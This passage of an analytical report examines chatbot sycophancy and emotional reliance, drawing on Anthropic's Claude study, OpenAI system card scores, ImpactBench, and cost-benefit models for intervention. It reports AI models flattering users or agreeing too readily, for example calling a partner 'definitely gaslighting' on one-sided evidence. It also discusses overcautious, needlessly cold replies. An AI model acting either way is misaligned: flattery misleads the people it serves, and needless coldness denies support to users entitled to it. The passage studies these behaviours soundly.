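Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, meaning it agreed with or praised the user too readily. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, where Claude might agree, for example, that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. Relationships were a much more common topic than spirituality. By Anthropic's percentages, relationship conversations made up about 1,100 of the 3,400 sycophantic ones, or about a third.

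Users disputed what Claude told them in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks this happens because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when someone objects.

The company then invented relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. The researchers tested the new models by giving them the opening of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Each new model had to continue as if it had written the flattery itself. Claude Opus 4.7 was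 sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and less often in other areas too.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the new scenarios caused the fall, because many other things changed between the two models. The test may also exaggerate the fall. If some of the test conversations came from Opus 4.6's own failures, they would make that model look worse than it usually is.

Sycophancy is also different from reliance. Someone who gets flattering advice about her boyfriend may never use the chatbot again, and people can come to depend on a chatbot that is always frank. Flattery could still contribute to reliance by damaging the relationships people would otherwise turn to. In the study, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but we can't tell from transcripts whether more would have done so without Claude.

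### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

OpenAI has trained its models against reliance more directly. When it published the 0.15% estimate, it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It had already updated ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people. In its example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it easier.

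OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's guide rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. A language model graded the replies.

OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which probably exaggerates the improvement. Even a new model that was no better overall would fail on partly different cases, so it would score higher than the old models on this test. The improvement is probably too large for this to be the main explanation. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. On the automated test, undesired replies fell by 95%, but that test compared the new model with a different one.

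OpenAI also estimates that undesired replies in this area fell by about 80% in real traffic. It doesn't give the rate before or after, so the fall could be from 10% to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%.

All these results describe what ChatGPT writes, not its effect on the people who read it. Suppose ChatGPT used to tell the lonely man that it understood him better than anyone, and now suggests that he call his brother. His conversations now pass the test they used to fail, but if he ignores the suggestion and keeps typing until three, he is as reliant as before. The number of reliant people might have fallen a lot since October 2025, or it might have risen because a more sensible chatbot is easier to trust.

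### Scores for the 2026 models

As models approached perfect scores on some older tests, OpenAI turned to harder ones. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in April, describes long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies. The score is the share of the chatbot's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Scores for emotional reliance appear in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, and in *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT.

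| Model | Published | Replies that complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | July | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | July | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | July | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | August | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August | 96.1% |

OpenAI warns that scores from different documents generally aren't comparable. Even within the July results, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4, so an improvement in one model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

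Small differences in these scores can also matter more than they seem to, because each score is the share of replies that follow the rules, and a reliant person reads many replies. The August score for GPT-5.6 Sol implies that 3.9% of its replies broke the rules. If each reply carried that risk independently, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply. For the model it replaced, which scored 98.9%, the figure would be 20%. In practice, bad replies probably cluster in fewer conversations, and OpenAI chose these cases to be difficult, so neither figure applies to ordinary chats. OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies when it tried the new model on real users.

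The August document also includes a test with stricter standards for users under 18, on which the models scored between 92.1% and 94.4% for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the under-18 test. The document also has a rule, for users of all ages, that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

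Researchers outside the companies have found more problems. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues put ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations and found that they avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. This is compatible with OpenAI's scores because the benchmark covers 809 kinds of behaviour, including many that concern learning or privacy, and emotional support was a common strength among the models. The models differed by 38.6 points in how well they avoided harm but by only 15.9 points in how helpful they were. That suggests developers have considerable control over harmful behaviour, though this benchmark also measures replies and not their effects on people.

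### The cost of acting on weak signs

A chatbot that brushed everyone off would probably score very well on a test that only penalizes replies encouraging dependence. Whether people would be better off depends on how many of them are reliant.

If a chatbot has a million users and 0.15% of them are reliant, it has 1,500 reliant users. Suppose the model acts on signs that 1% of users (10,000 people) show, such as saying that they prefer the chatbot to their friends. As with the break reminder for flagged users, most of the people it reaches aren't reliant. Even if all 1,500 reliant users showed the signs, the other 8,500 people (85%) wouldn't be reliant. If 80% of reliant users showed them, the model would reach 1,200 reliant users and 8,800 others.

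Suppose that acting means making the model less warm, so that it cuts personal conversations short and tells people to talk to someone they know. This might help one in ten of the 1,200 reliant users it reaches, or 120 people. But if one in 20 of the 8,800 others had nobody else to confide in and now stops confiding at all, 440 people lose their only support. At the same rates, ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, would be less warm to more than ten million people who aren't reliant. The protests over GPT-4o show how strongly some users feel about losing a warm model.

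To compare the two groups, we have to put a value on each outcome. Acting is worthwhile on average if

chance that the user is reliant > cost / (benefit + cost)

where the benefit is the average gain to a reliant user and the cost is the average loss to anyone else. If the benefit is four times the cost, the model should act when the chance is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. That chance depends on how common reliance is as well as on the signs. In the table, 80% of reliant users and 0.88% of others show the weak signs, while 40% and 0.1% show the strong ones.

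| | Chance of reliance, if 0.15% of all users are reliant | Chance of reliance, if 3% are |
|---|---|---|
| User shows weak signs | 12% | 74% |
| User shows strong signs | 38% | 93% |

At the lower prevalence, a model with a 20% threshold should act only on strong signs, even though it will miss 900 of the 1,500 reliant users. At the higher prevalence, it should act on weak signs too. Developers who don't know which prevalence is right can't tell which policy does more good.

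They can also make the intervention gentler. OpenAI's example reply is friendly and leaves the user free to carry on, so it does little harm to someone who isn't reliant. If the benefit to a reliant person were 20 times that harm, the threshold would be about 5%. The model could then reply that way to anyone who showed the weak signs and save firmer replies for people who showed strong ones. But a gentle reply may also help less, and a person who hears the same suggestion every night may learn to skip it. The studies described here don't show whether it leads anyone to call a friend.

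OpenAI checks for some kinds of excessive caution. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released in September. The benchmark tests whether replies are helpful as well as safe in conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships, because most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies.

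### Using prevalence to test and compare models

Prevalence data would also help developers choose between models that fail in different ways. Suppose model A responds well to 98% of reliant users but is needlessly cold to 10% of everyone else, while model B responds well to 90% of reliant users and is needlessly cold to 1% of everyone else. On a test with equal numbers of reliant and other users, they score nearly the same, with averages of 94% for A and 94.5% for B. The difference between them is much larger among a million real users.

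| | If 0.15% are reliant | If 3% are reliant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant users model A fails | 30 | 600 |
| Reliant users model B fails | 150 | 3,000 |
| Others model A treats coldly | 99,850 | 97,000 |
| Others model B treats coldly | 9,985 | 9,700 |

At the lower prevalence, choosing A over B means treating about 750 more people coldly for each additional reliant user who gets a good response. At the higher prevalence, it means treating about 36 more people coldly. The test still needs plenty of reliant users, because a random sample of 1,000 people would include only one or two at a prevalence of 0.15%. Developers can include more reliant users than a random sample would and then weight the results to match the real population, as survey researchers do.

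Test conversations should also resemble real ones. Transluce, an independent evaluator, made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental health support. Its evaluation, published in August 2026, covers suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. Anyone building a similar test for reliance would need to know how reliant people write, including those who never mention their attachment.

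The most important use of prevalence data would be to find out whether a new model leaves fewer people reliant. Tests run before release can't show this. To forecast how often a new model will give some kinds of bad reply, OpenAI has it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. It predicted, for example, that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the users in those conversations were responding to the old model, so the method can't predict whether they would have come to depend on the new one.

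A company could test whether a new model reduces reliance by randomly giving some users the new model and others the old one for three months. If 0.15% of people with the old model were reliant at the end, and the new model reduced this by a fifth, the company would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is too many to interview. If it ran the experiment only among heavy users, and 5% of those with the old model were reliant, it would need about 6,700 in each group to detect the same proportional reduction.

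To compare the groups, researchers would have to ask people in both about their lives outside the chat. They should also ask whether people use other chatbots, because someone who stops confiding in ChatGPT may have moved to a companion app. The company shouldn't rely on a classifier that reads the chats. If the new model responds less warmly to declarations of love, people may stop making them, and the classifier would flag fewer users even if just as many were losing sleep and avoiding their friends.
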